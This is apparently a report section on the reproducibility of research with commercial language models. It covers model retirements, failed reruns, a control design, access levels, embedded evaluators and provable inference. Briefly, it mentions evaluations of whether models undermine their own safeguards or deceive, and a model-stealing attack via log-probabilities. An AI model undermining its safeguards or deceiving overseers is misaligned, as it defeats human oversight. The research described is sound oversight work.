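Other researchers can check a published result by reproducing it, which means rerunning the study with the original materials and model, or by replicating it, which means repeating the study from scratch. If the new result differs, the first one may have been wrong, the second team may have used a different method, or the model may have changed. The second team can rule out a change in an open-weight model by running the same weights, but for a closed-weight model they would need tests for change that cover the whole time between the two studies. Once the provider withdraws a closed-weight model, nobody can rerun the experiment.

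### Reruns of studies that used OpenAI's models

In *Reflections on the Reproducibility of Commercial LLM Performance in Empirical Software Engineering*, Angermeir, Amougou and colleagues (2025) tried to rerun studies from two leading 2024 software-engineering conferences. The table shows how many articles remained at each stage.

| Stage | Articles |
|---|---|
| Reported experiments with language models | 85 |
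| Used OpenAI's models | 69 |
| Also seemed to have complete code and data | 18 |
| Were fit to rerun | 5 |
| Partly reproduced | 2 |
| Fully reproduced | 0 |

Dong, Locatelli and colleagues (2026), in *Critical Model Lifecycle Dependency for Scientific Progress*, describe the result from Angermeir's team as a failure to fully reproduce any of 85 studies, but the team could rerun only five.

Most of the articles dropped out for reasons unrelated to OpenAI. Of the 85, 35 shared no code or data and another 15 shared too little to be usable. Among the 18 that looked complete, six were missing parts, and five relied at least partly on a model that OpenAI had withdrawn. Two of those five were still fit to rerun because they had also used other models. The other three had further recorded problems, such as faulty code or a discontinued outside service, so a withdrawn model was never the only recorded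 obstacle to rerunning a study.

That would no longer be true, because at least four of the five reruns used GPT-4 or GPT-3.5 Turbo, and OpenAI scheduled both for shutdown on 23 October 2026.

#### Why the results differed

Angermeir and colleagues ran each study up to 30 times, or fewer if the cost approached $500, and estimated the range that should contain 95% of the results. The largest gap between published and rerun results was in a study of translation between programming languages. Pan and colleagues had reported that GPT-4 translated 79.9% of Python programs correctly, but none of the 15 reruns exceeded 56%.

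Random variation can't explain a gap that large. But Pan and colleagues hadn't specified a version of GPT-4, so the second team chose gpt-4-0613. The team also had to build the software that ran the translated programs. The gap could come from the model, the software or the original figure, and the reruns don't show which.

There is similar doubt about the other studies. Siddiq and colleagues used the June 2023 version of GPT-3.5 Turbo, but their code didn't specify it, and the rerun used a later version. Ahmed and colleagues proposed a way of adding information to prompts for summarising code. In the rerun, their method still did slightly better than a simpler one on Java, but it now did worse on Python and PHP. Angermeir's team suspect that a newer version of the model needed different prompts. If so, the original conclusion may have been correct for a version that the article didn't name.

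"Fully reproduced" is also a strict standard, since it seems to require every original figure to fall within its range. If a perfect rerun had a 95% chance of matching each of 32 independent figures, it would match all of them only about 19% of the time. One of the partly reproduced studies matched on 25 of 32. Seven misses are more than chance would usually produce, but they were small, such as an original score of 0.881 against a range of 0.896 to 0.902. In the other partly reproduced study, one measure varied between 50% and 82% from run to run, so almost any plausible original figure would have matched. The 24-point gap in the translation study is more worrying than the fact that no study was fully reproduced.

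### How soon models disappear

When OpenAI calls a model deprecated, customers can still use it, but the company has announced a shutdown date. After that date, customers can no longer use it through the standard API, though OpenAI says some developers may be able to keep access for longer by arranging dedicated capacity.

Wolfrath, Conroy and colleagues (2026), in *Model Retirement Creates Reproducibility Risk in Biomedical AI Publications*, compared these dates with the dates of biomedical papers published since 2022. They found 8,931 mentions of specific models in the papers' abstracts. In 3,715 cases (41.6%), the provider had retired the model, or was due to retire it, within two years of publication. In 256 of these cases (2.9% of all mentions), the model was retired before the paper appeared. For example, Anthropic retired Claude Sonnet 3.5 in October 2025, and a third of the 172 papers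 that named it were published after that.

The 41.6% figure describes how little time readers have to rerun the work. It doesn't mean that 41.6% of the results are wrong or that anyone has tried and failed to reproduce them.

The figure is also out of date. Wolfrath and colleagues collected retirement dates in July 2026. Their date of 23 October 2026 for GPT-4, GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 Turbo and o1 matches the one in OpenAI's *Deprecations*. But GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini had no retirement date in July, and OpenAI has since announced that it will shut them down on 14 January 2027. Together they account for 1,426 papers. Counting all of these would raise the share to about 58%, but the true figure is lower because papers published before mid-January 2025 fall outside the two-year limit.

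The study itself faces the same problem. The researchers used the August 2024 snapshot of GPT-4o to find the model names in the abstracts, and that snapshot is among those OpenAI will shut down in January. The researchers used it through Microsoft's Azure service, which may keep it available for longer.

Dong and colleagues examined the full text, rather than the abstracts, of 74,029 papers on language processing published since 2018. Of these, 20,575 used a closed-weight model from OpenAI, Google or Anthropic. By 24 June 2026, 71.6% of that group had used at least one version that its provider had since deprecated, and 34.3% had used at least one that was already shut down. Every closed-weight model used had been shut down in only 1,348 papers (6.6%). These figures will have risen since June, because 6,513 of the papers used GPT-4.

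Only 14% of the mentions of closed-weight models in those papers give an exact snapshot. For general names such as "GPT-4", the researchers had to apply the dates for the whole model family. This is imprecise because versions with the same general name can be withdrawn at different times. The May 2024 version of GPT-4o was due to be withdrawn in October 2026, while the other two stay available until January 2027. If a paper says only "GPT-4o", a reader in December 2026 can't tell whether the version it used is still available.

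Many of the OpenAI models in the experiments on word bans, formats and wording will also be gone within months.

| Model | Where it appears in those experiments | Shutdown date |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Changes of wording | 11 December 2026 |
| gpt-5-nano | Required formats | 11 December 2026 |
| GPT-4o-mini | Word and punctuation bans, long JSON template | 14 January 2027 |
| GPT-4o, August and November 2024 versions | Long JSON template, judge for the word bans | 14 January 2027 |
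| gpt-5.4-nano | Required formats | 1 April 2027 |

Researchers can't count on long notice. OpenAI announced the January shutdowns on 14 October, three months ahead. It says it gives at least six months' notice for generally available models unless safety or compliance requires less, but it gives no reason for the shorter notice in this case. Its published dates are also sometimes inconsistent. In August 2026, it listed gpt-4-1106-preview both as shut down on 26 March and as due to shut down on 23 October.

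### What saved answers can and can't rescue

*How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?* (Sarkar, 2026) audits an experiment that, within weeks, could no longer be rerun. The experiment tested whether models gave the same answer each time they were asked to list the rules and conditions in a prompt. Sarkar took the measurements between 30 May and 11 June 2026. By 17 August, the service had withdrawn ten of the 15 models in the study, including four of the eight in the main results.

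These were open-weight models that Sarkar used through a commercial hosting service. If the weights of the withdrawn models can still be downloaded, someone with suitable hardware could run them, though perhaps not with the host's settings. Sarkar's statement that nobody can re-examine them would then be too pessimistic. Outsiders have no such option when a closed-weight model is withdrawn.

Sarkar had saved 293 raw answers, so mistakes could be found and corrected without running the models again. One analysis asked how many repeated runs it took for a result to settle. The documentation described a tolerance relative to the average, but the program used a fixed number. Results settled early in 80 of 98 cases under one definition and in only 50 under the other. Sarkar could also go back and check whether the saved answers were correct as well as consistent.

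Sarkar couldn't tell from the saved material why a DeepSeek model had returned nothing in 27 attempts. Sarkar had first blamed the model's availability, then noticed that the testing program stopped waiting after 60 seconds, which may be too short for a model that reasons at length. A single request with a longer limit might have answered the question, but the service had already retired the model.

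### Repeating the comma test in 2027

A second team that wants to repeat the comma test on GPT-4o-mini next year will have two weeks to do it, because both GPT-4o-mini and the judge, GPT-4o, are due to shut down on 14 January. OpenAI lists only one dated version of the GPT-4o-mini text model, so the team can be fairly sure which snapshot to use. They can be less sure about the judge, because Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues describe it in their set-up only as GPT-4o, which has had three versions.

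The team should also run Llama-3.1-8B as a control, from an archived copy of the weights used in the original experiment. Nobody can change those weights, so a different result for Llama has to come from something else. The full design would be:

1. Ask both models the original 40 questions, with and without the original sentence banning commas, and collect three answers to each version. That makes 240 answers per model.
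2. Use the original settings: temperature 0.7, a limit of 1,024 tokens, and top-p 0.9, which restricts sampling to the likeliest tokens that together have 90% of the probability.
3. Have the same judge compare the answers from both models, using the original judge prompt and a random order.
4. Ask the first team for their saved answers, and have the judge score those again too.

In the original experiment, the comma ban lowered the comprehensiveness score by 42.1% for GPT-4o-mini and 31.0% for Llama. The table shows invented results for the repeat.

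| New loss for GPT-4o-mini (%) | New loss for Llama (%) | Likeliest explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 41 | 32 | The original result holds |
| 20 | 31 | OpenAI's service changed, or one of the two GPT-4o-mini runs was faulty |
| 21 | 10 | The judge or another shared part of the method changed |
| 42 | 10 | The new Llama run is faulty, or two errors cancelled out for GPT-4o-mini |

The important number is the difference between the two changes. In the second row, GPT-4o-mini's loss falls by 22.1 points and Llama's stays the same, so whatever happened affected only GPT-4o-mini. In the third row, both fall by about 21 points, probably because the judge's scores shifted. A change to OpenAI's model would be unlikely to match the shift in Llama's scores so closely.

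With 40 questions, a small difference could easily be due to chance. If the loss on a single question typically differs from the average by 15 points, and the four results are independent, the margin of error on the difference between the changes is about 9 points. The team could reduce this margin by asking more questions, as long as they ran the new ones on both models and analysed them separately from the original 40.

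#### Separating the model from the rest

The control helps detect only faults that affect both models. Llama runs on the team's own computer, so running it can't reveal a mistake in the code that calls OpenAI's API. The second row of the table is therefore the hardest to interpret.

If the judge scores the first team's saved GPT-4o-mini answers again and the loss is still about 42%, a scoring mistake is unlikely, and the answers did get worse under the ban, at least by this judge's scoring. The teams should then compare their requests line by line. If the requests match and the difference in results is well outside the margin of error, a change in OpenAI's service is the most likely explanation, though the comparison wouldn't show which part changed.

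#### When the judge changes

The judge is also a closed-weight model, and changing it may affect the model under test and the control differently. In the original experiment, replacing GPT-4o-mini with GPT-4o as the judge raised the measured loss under the comma ban from 27.0% to 31.0% for Llama, but from 60.9% to 71.0% for Qwen-2.5-7B. If one had been the model under test and the other the control, subtracting one change from the other would have left a false difference of about six points.

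Scoring the old answers again avoids this. If the current judge finds a loss of 30% in the old GPT-4o-mini answers instead of 42.1%, the team should compare the loss in its new answers with 30%, because the same judge produced both figures. The team could also add an open-weight judge and archive its weights, so that later teams can score every set of answers in the same way. Word counts don't require a judge. If the new comma-free answers are as short as the old ones but their scores are much higher, the judge has probably changed.

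#### After the shutdown

From 15 January, most people will no longer be able to run the GPT-4o-mini half of the experiment. OpenAI recommends gpt-6-luna as a replacement, but its advice is for customers who need a working service. If gpt-6-luna lost only 5% under the comma ban, that would be useful to know, but it wouldn't show that the original figure for GPT-4o-mini was wrong.

Researchers could still run the Llama control. If Llama again lost about 31% with an archived judge that had also scored the original answers, the questions and procedure would be sound, and a basic mistake in the original experiment would be less likely. But only the saved answers could confirm the figure for GPT-4o-mini, and only for the questions already asked.

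Old code can also fail without anyone noticing. *When the Model Retires* (2026) examines open-source applications whose models were withdrawn, and reports that some applications caught the error and presented it as the model's output. A research script that did this would record the same error message with and without the comma ban. The judge would give both versions roughly the same low score, so the measured loss would be close to zero. A careless reader might conclude that OpenAI had fixed the problem.

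### What researchers should report

Each item in the table costs little at the time of the experiment, and most are hard or impossible to recover later.

| Item | What it makes possible | What it can't do |
|---|---|---|
| Exact snapshot name | Others can use the same version while it is available | Keep the version in service or fix the filters and servers around it |
| Date of each request | Readers can check for known faults and announced changes | Reveal a change that nobody noticed |
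| Prompts, settings and route of access | Others can repeat the method on any model | Recover hidden instructions or defaults |
| Raw answers, including errors | Anyone can score them again and correct the analysis | Show how the model would have answered a different prompt |
| Results for an archived open-weight model | Others can check that they have repeated the method correctly | Stand in for the closed-weight model |

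Knowing when a model was tested, and through which provider, can help readers connect an odd result with a known fault, such as Anthropic's routing fault of August 2025, whose severity varied by day and by provider.

Researchers often leave out even basic details. Of the 85 software-engineering articles, only 29 gave the temperature and 50 described the prompts. Eight identified the model only by a term such as "ChatGPT" or "LLM".

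Researchers should keep their own copies of all this. OpenAI planned to shut down its reusable prompts and its Evals testing platform on 30 November 2026. Anyone who had stored the only copy of an experiment there had to move it by then.

Dong and colleagues propose a checklist that includes most of these items, along with the cost of the experiment, the model's announced shutdown date, and a plan for after the shutdown. Researchers can plan to release the raw answers, name an open-weight substitute and report its results, or simply warn readers that exact replication will be impossible. None of the four existing checklists that Dong's team compared with its own includes the shutdown date or the plan.

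There is little direct evidence that such checklists make results easier to reproduce. Angermeir and colleagues found no reported feature that distinguished the studies they could partly reproduce from those they couldn't, but five studies are too few to find one. They also found that about half of the articles with an official badge for reusable code and data had materials that were incomplete, poorly documented or didn't work. A completed checklist can't replace having someone outside the team run the code while the model is still available.

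### Findings that outlast a model

Withdrawing a model does less damage to a finding that holds across many models. Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues found response collapse in all seven instruction-tuned models they tested, and six of those have downloadable weights. Anyone with the hardware can keep testing the claim that instruction-tuned models write less when told to avoid commas. But the January shutdown removes the means to recheck the only direct evidence that a closed-weight model does this too.

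Some evidence suggests that broad patterns survive better than exact figures. In *Revisiting Feedback-Driven LLM Code Repair*, Lalonde, Keddache and colleagues (2026) repeated parts of a 2025 study in which models repaired faulty Python programs using different kinds of feedback. On average, GPT-4o repaired 55.6% of the programs, compared with 56.4% in the original, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet repaired 60.2%, compared with 60.8%. Both models again did best when they saw the results of failed tests. So a replication on closed-weight models can succeed, although nobody can now repeat the Claude tests through Anthropic's ordinary service.

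Smaller differences didn't hold up as well. The original study had also compared seven versions of the prompt, whose scores differed by only about five points. The version without repair guidelines came last in the original and joint third in the replication. Although the models were still available, the team had to leave out another part because the original researchers hadn't published which 100 tasks they had used.

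A pattern that holds across models can still depend on the setting. When Lalonde and colleagues tried a similar experiment on Java programs with GPT-4o-mini, giving the model test results was no longer significantly better than simply telling it that the code was wrong. The language, the testing tools and the model had all changed, and the sample was much smaller, so the cause is unclear. Ahmed and colleagues' prompting method lost its advantage in two of three languages when it was rerun, which is another reason not to assume that a pattern will last.

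The models tested also need to be different enough. Dong and colleagues found OpenAI models in 95% of the papers that used a closed-weight model from one of the three main providers. If a pattern appears in five OpenAI models, it may come from how OpenAI trains them. The seven models in the comma experiment come from several developers, which makes the finding more general, but all date from 2024 or 2025. Repeating the test on each new flagship, with the same archived Llama model as a control, would show whether the pattern is fading. This would take only 240 new answers per model, though the test couldn't be repeated exactly on flagships that no longer accept a temperature setting.

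## Which conclusions need more than black-box access?

Outsiders can measure how much worse GPT-4o-mini's answers get when it is told not to use commas, but they can't find out whether instruction tuning made it vulnerable to this. For that, they would need the base version of the model, which OpenAI hasn't released. They would still need it even if OpenAI kept GPT-4o-mini running forever and never changed it.

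### Describing, comparing and explaining a model

Michaelov and colleagues set out which research claims a closed-weight model can support. The table follows their scheme, with examples based on the word bans.

| Claim | Example | Is a closed-weight model enough? | Is an open-weight model enough? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A behaviour can occur | The model once explained vaccines in 55 words | Yes | Yes |
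| A solution is correct, and others can check it | A mathematical proof | Yes | Yes |
| A model performs at a certain level | It loses 31% of its comprehensiveness under the bans | Only if the version is fixed | Yes |
| One model does better than another | GPT-4o-mini loses more than Llama-3.1-8B | Only if the version is fixed and the language model is responsible for the result | Yes |
| A model behaves this way for a certain reason, judging by its outputs | It plans a short answer when it sees a ban | Only if the provider also supplies information it now withholds | Yes |
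| A model behaves this way for a certain reason, judging by its internals | Its internal state sets the length in advance | No | Sometimes |

The conditions for closed-weight models come from three problems. The versioning problem is that the provider may change or withdraw the model. The credit assignment problem is that a researcher may mistake the effect of a filter, hidden prompt or tool for the behaviour of the language model itself. For example, a chatbot with a calculator does arithmetic better than its language model does alone. The information restriction problem is that the service withholds data the researcher needs.

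Michaelov and colleagues illustrate the last problem with a test of whether a model's text fits the physical world. Marissa has forgotten her pillow on a camping trip, so she fills an old sweater with something. A model that passes should give "leaves" a higher probability than "water", but neither may be its most probable word, so the text it generates may not show which of the two it rates higher. Asking the model which word makes more sense is a different test, because it also measures how well the model answers questions. The researchers know of no closed-weight model since GPT-3 and Jurassic-1, both long withdrawn, that let users look up the probability of any word they chose.

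The framework is a good guide, but parts of it are too strict. Michaelov and colleagues say that findings about a closed-weight model reliably apply only to the particular runs tested. The monitoring evidence doesn't justify that much caution over short periods. For instance, hourly checks of one GPT-4o snapshot detected no change in about half a year. A week-old result is usually still good evidence about a model, though a year-old result is much weaker evidence.

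Their checklist also requires the model's output probabilities for robustness checks on real-world tasks. But the comma experiment measured a loss of robustness using only the model's text output. Probabilities would mainly have made small effects easier to detect.

Outside testing of a closed-weight model can support one kind of causal claim. If a tester sends the same questions with and without a ban, in random order, a consistent difference between the two sets of answers must come from the ban, but the tester can't tell which part of the service reacts to it.

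### Is it enough to test the whole product?

Customers never use the language model on its own, so it is reasonable to argue that researchers should test the complete products. Michaelov and colleagues accept much of this argument. They say that if providers kept each version unchanged, researchers could evaluate and compare commercial products, though they couldn't reliably infer why one did better. They also consider products the right subject for research on how AI affects people, and note that a single example of a harmful behaviour can matter.

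The reply is right for someone choosing a service. A publisher whose house style forbids semicolons, for example, only needs to know how good the product's drafts are under that rule.

The cause of a test result matters when someone applies the result elsewhere. When Anthropic told Claude to keep its answers short in Claude Code, a test of that product would have measured a real loss for its users. A researcher who attributed the loss to Opus 4.7 itself would have wrongly predicted that it would also appear through the API. Anthropic could fix the problem by deleting a line from a prompt, but a weakness in the weights would have needed new training or a workaround.

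Outsiders can sometimes narrow down the cause of a failure by testing one model through several routes. If answers collapse in a chat app but not through the API, something in the app is probably responsible. If they collapse in both, and also when another company hosts the model, the weights become the most likely cause. The cause could still be a filter or other software that all the routes share. Even so, these comparisons can sometimes reduce the credit assignment problem, although Michaelov and colleagues say there is currently no reliable way to do so from outside.

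### Which tests of response collapse work from outside?

Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues used eight kinds of test to measure and explain the collapse. The table shows what each requires.

| Test | Question | What the tester needs |
|---|---|---|
| Side-by-side scoring | Does the ban make answers worse? | Text |
| Human ratings | Do people notice the loss? | Text |
| Counting claims | How much content disappears? | Text |
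| Two-pass rewriting | Can the model write a full answer under the ban? | Text |
| Early token differences | Does the answer take a different course from the start? | Log-probabilities, or many short samples |
| Perplexity | Is the constrained text unusual for the base model? | The base model's probabilities for a chosen text |
| Base-model comparison | Did instruction tuning create the weakness? | The base model |
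| Internal probes | Does the internal state predict the length? | The weights |

Four of these tests need only text. Two-pass rewriting would be the most useful to add for GPT-4o-mini, because it would show whether the model can write at length without commas. The original test used ten questions and two bans, so repeating it would take only about 60 answers.

#### The first few words

To measure how early tokens differed, the researchers used five questions and two bans. They recorded the 50 most likely tokens at each of the first 20 positions, with and without the ban, and calculated the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the two sets of probabilities. The divergence is 0 when the sets are identical and 1 when they share no tokens. Over the first three positions, it averaged 0.46 for Qwen, 0.51 for Mistral and 0.54 for Llama.

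Some services return the 20 most likely tokens, which may be nearly as useful as the top 50 because a few tokens usually have most of the probability. A tester who sees only the text can instead count how often answers begin in a particular way. If 18 of 20 unrestricted answers began with a heading and only 4 of 20 comma-free answers did, the difference would be very unlikely to be due to chance.

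Neither method works as well on a model that reasons before answering. The model may have generated thousands of hidden tokens before its first visible word, and the decision to give a short answer could be anywhere in them.

#### Base models and internal states

Outside testers have no full substitute for comparing GPT-4o-mini with its own base model. They could compare it with an open-weight base model, but the two would differ in size, training data and much else. OpenAI could solve this by offering GPT-4o-mini's base model through its API, without releasing the weights.

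The internal probes require data from inside the model, but that access doesn't guarantee a good experiment. Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues trained the probes for tuned models on 120 prompts and those for base models on only 30. Llama-3.1-8B produces about 4,000 numbers per token at each layer, so a probe trained on 30 examples could easily predict badly even if those numbers contained the length. The researchers say the negative results are unambiguous regardless of sample size, but the small sample makes them weak evidence that base models lack the pattern.

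### What does each level of access add?

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024), an early case for wider access, argues that auditors who can use a model's weights and internal states can attack it more effectively, interpret it better and fine-tune it (train it further on their own examples). Auditors also benefit from what the paper calls outside-the-box access, meaning documents, data and internal test results about how the company built and deployed the model. The paper recommends that audits state what access the auditors had, since finding no problems is stronger evidence when the auditors could examine the model's internals.

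The table gives the main benefits and costs of each level.

| Access | What it adds for a robustness study | Main cost to the provider |
|---|---|---|
| Text | The size of the effect on users | Little beyond running the service |
| Log-probabilities | Small changes become cheap to detect | Competitors can copy the model more easily |
| Fine-tuning | Whether a little training removes the weakness | Users may train away the model's refusals |
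| Weights, including the base model | Probes, the base-model comparison and a permanent copy | Nobody can recall a stolen copy |
| Training records | Which data or training stage is responsible | Trade secrets and personal data may leak |
| Staff-like access | Logs, internal tests and known faults | Evaluators may see almost anything confidential |

Log-probabilities are useful to researchers, but they can also reveal part of a model. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), Carlini, Paleka and colleagues used them to recover the complete final layer of two small OpenAI models for less than $20. That is far from the whole model, but it explains why a company might restrict access to log-probabilities.

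Fine-tuning would allow a test that nobody appears to have run on a commercial model. A researcher could train the model on a few hundred full-length answers written without commas, then ask it new questions and ban semicolons in the answers. If the answers no longer collapsed, the model probably had the ability all along and had learned a bad habit. If they improved only when commas were banned, the training had probably taught it a narrow skill.

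Researchers with access to training records could test some of the guesses in published studies. For example, the records might show whether OpenAI trained gpt-5.4-nano on enforced JSON but not on XML, and whether human raters preferred short answers when a request contained a restriction.

Researchers can sometimes study this kind of question on an open model instead. Michaelov and colleagues list OLMo among the few model families with public training data, code and checkpoints (copies of the model saved during training). Testing the checkpoints of OLMo-3-7B, which collapsed under the bans, could show when the weakness appears, and the data from that stage might suggest why. The answer might not apply to GPT-4o-mini, but it would be better evidence about the mechanism than anything an outsider can get from OpenAI's API.

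More access doesn't help answer every question. An auditor with a copy of Claude Sonnet 4's weights in August 2025 would have missed the routing fault, because it was in Anthropic's servers. Server logs would have been more useful.

A provider could also run a researcher's code on its own computers and return only the results. Michaelov and colleagues point to the National Deep Inference Fabric, a public service in the United States that gives researchers free access to the internal states of open-weight models. A provider could offer a stricter version for a closed-weight model. The R² of a length probe, for example, is a single number and would reveal almost nothing about the weights. But the researcher would have to trust the provider to run the code on the right model and report the true number.

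### Evaluators inside the companies

In 2026, some companies began to let outside evaluators see much more than customers do. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI, ran a pilot in February and March with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, each company gave it access to its most capable internal models, including their raw reasoning. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* describes a separate review of a risk report by Anthropic, for which METR saw five passages missing from the public version and a draft of an internal review, and received answers to more than two dozen questions.

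In September 2026, Apollo Research, another evaluator, argued in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* that testing a finished model shortly before release is not enough. The paper cites Casper's team among earlier critics and adds that some of the worst problems could arise while a company is using a model internally. Much also depends on the company's own monitoring and procedures, which no test of the model can reveal, so the case for access extends to the company as well as the model.

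#### METR at Anthropic

Anthropic announced on 15 October that it had started giving a METR team access similar to an employee's (*An update on independent evaluators*, 2026). The team's six members use company equipment and workspace (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*, 2026). Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes, but it can require some redactions (Boero, *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, 2026). Anthropic's reason for the redactions is that some of the information could help malicious people or is commercially sensitive.

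The first major result shows how much this exception can matter. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates how much faster Anthropic is improving its models. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff eleven weeks, and drew on around fifteen interviews and internal data on benchmarks, computing and staffing. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

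METR could publish its main conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR had the right to disclose the redactions, and it listed which kinds of important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Readers therefore know roughly what evidence is missing, but they can't check the reasoning that depends on it.

In a letter of 4 December to the chair of a committee of Britain's House of Commons, White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, declined to provide the unredacted report. White accepted that the redactions make METR's work hard for others to verify and called this a trade-off that the company continues to assess.

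#### OpenAI's assessors

OpenAI announced its own pilots on 16 November. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as the assessors. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

Apollo will have six people inside OpenAI for four months to study whether models try to undermine their own or their successors' safeguards, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Apollo considers its right to explain the conditions and limits of the work publicly essential. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week on-site review of how well OpenAI's internal tests detect behaviour such as deception and manipulation.

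Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the pilots but argues that they fall short of the employee-level access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged in September. Access limited to an agreed scope is narrower than an employee's, but it could still be enough to answer a well-defined question.

#### How independent are they?

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, rejects the comparison because Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has. Gyges also quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to people at AI companies, and that it works in a research centre that also hosts some of those people.

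The lack of authority is a serious weakness if the aim is to stop a company from doing something dangerous, but it matters less if the aim is to establish facts. The social ties matter for both aims, because readers who can't see the evidence have to rely on the evaluator's judgement.

#### What they could do for robustness research

The announced projects concern alignment, safeguards and the speed of AI research. None tests whether banning commas makes a model's explanations much worse, but the same arrangement could settle some questions about commercial models with very little disclosure.

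Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that evaluators test specific safety claims made by developers. An evaluator could use this method to test Anthropic's promise not to change the weights behind an existing model ID. The evaluator would check the deployment records and publish whether Anthropic had kept the promise, with the date of any exception. Researchers would learn more about versioning from this than from months of outside monitoring, and the published result would reveal no trade secrets.

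### What does the law require?

The EU's AI Act requires companies to evaluate general-purpose models that pose what it calls systemic risk. It also lets the European Commission request access to a model through an API or other technical means, including source code. Companies can show that they comply by signing the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025), which is voluntary. Those that sign its safety chapter commit to having qualified outsiders evaluate these models, with exceptions such as when a company has looked for a qualified evaluator and can't find one. The code also calls for evaluators to have adequate access, which can go beyond text to internal states and hidden reasoning.

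Illinois is the first US state to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). California's SB 53 doesn't require such audits, but Ristea and Mavroudis say it does require companies to disclose and justify any "substantial modification" to an AI system.

These laws mainly address severe risks. None entitles an ordinary researcher to a commercial model's weights or base model. A company could comply with all of them without ever testing how its models respond to a house style.

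Ristea and Mavroudis describe an auditor who approves a model before its release and later wants to know whether customers are using the same one. If the company can change the configuration without changing the model's name, the auditor has to repeat the audit on a fixed schedule or accept that it may no longer apply. A legal duty to report substantial changes helps only if the company and the auditor agree on what is substantial. Adding one sentence to a system prompt might not seem substantial, but it can noticeably change the answers.

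Regulators have already faced this problem with Grok. In late December 2025, reports emerged that it could generate sexualised images of minors, and authorities in Europe and the United States took action. Ristea and Mavroudis say it remains unclear which version produced the images and which version xAI later deployed as a fix.

### Can a provider prove which configuration answered?

Ristea and Mavroudis describe how special hardware could give each configuration something like a file's hash. It would work roughly as follows:

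1. The provider loads the weights, system prompt and serving software into a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a computer that its operator can't secretly alter once it is running.
2. The hardware computes a hash of what the provider loaded and signs a report that ties this hash to a new digital key.
3. The service uses the key to sign each answer.
4. The tester checks both signatures and compares the hash with the one from an earlier test.

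The tester never sees the weights, but if the provider loads anything different, the hash changes. Comparing hashes would also catch a provider that tuned a new configuration to give the old answers to known test prompts, because the hash doesn't depend on the answers.

Users still have to trust the chip's manufacturer, and they have to trust the provider to set up the environment correctly. The method fails if the provider controls the whole system that produces the reports. The hash also covers only what is inside the protected environment, so if a router outside it adds a sentence to the request, the model's answer will still carry a valid signature. The tester could catch this only if the signature also covered the exact text the model received.

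Cryptography can reduce the reliance on hardware. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (November 2026) introduced FlashProve, a prototype that lets a provider commit to a particular model and then prove that the model produced a given response. It uses a zkSNARK, a short mathematical proof that a computation was done correctly, which anyone can check without seeing the secret data. Anthropic has released the code, but Pogorelec's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) reports that the method takes 70 to 95 times as much computation as generating an ordinary answer.

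A company couldn't do that much computation for every answer, but it might prove a random sample. Proving one answer in 1,000 would raise its total computation by roughly 7% to 10%. If the company had secretly used another model for 1% of its answers, 300 random checks would have a 95% chance of including at least one of them. The company would have to commit to its answers before learning which ones would be checked. Otherwise, it could use the model it claims to use for only those answers.

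Neither method shows what a configuration contains or whether it is good. A matching hash means only that the configuration is the same as before. An embedded evaluator could examine the configuration inside the company and publish its hash with the results. Customers could then check that they were using the configuration the evaluator had examined.

The hash would also change with every repair, even a trivial one. If it changed as often as OpenAI's backend identifiers, researchers would learn very little from it. Providers could instead publish separate hashes for the weights, the system prompt and the software, with a note on each change. If only the software had changed, researchers could then rerun a small part of the comma test instead of all of it.
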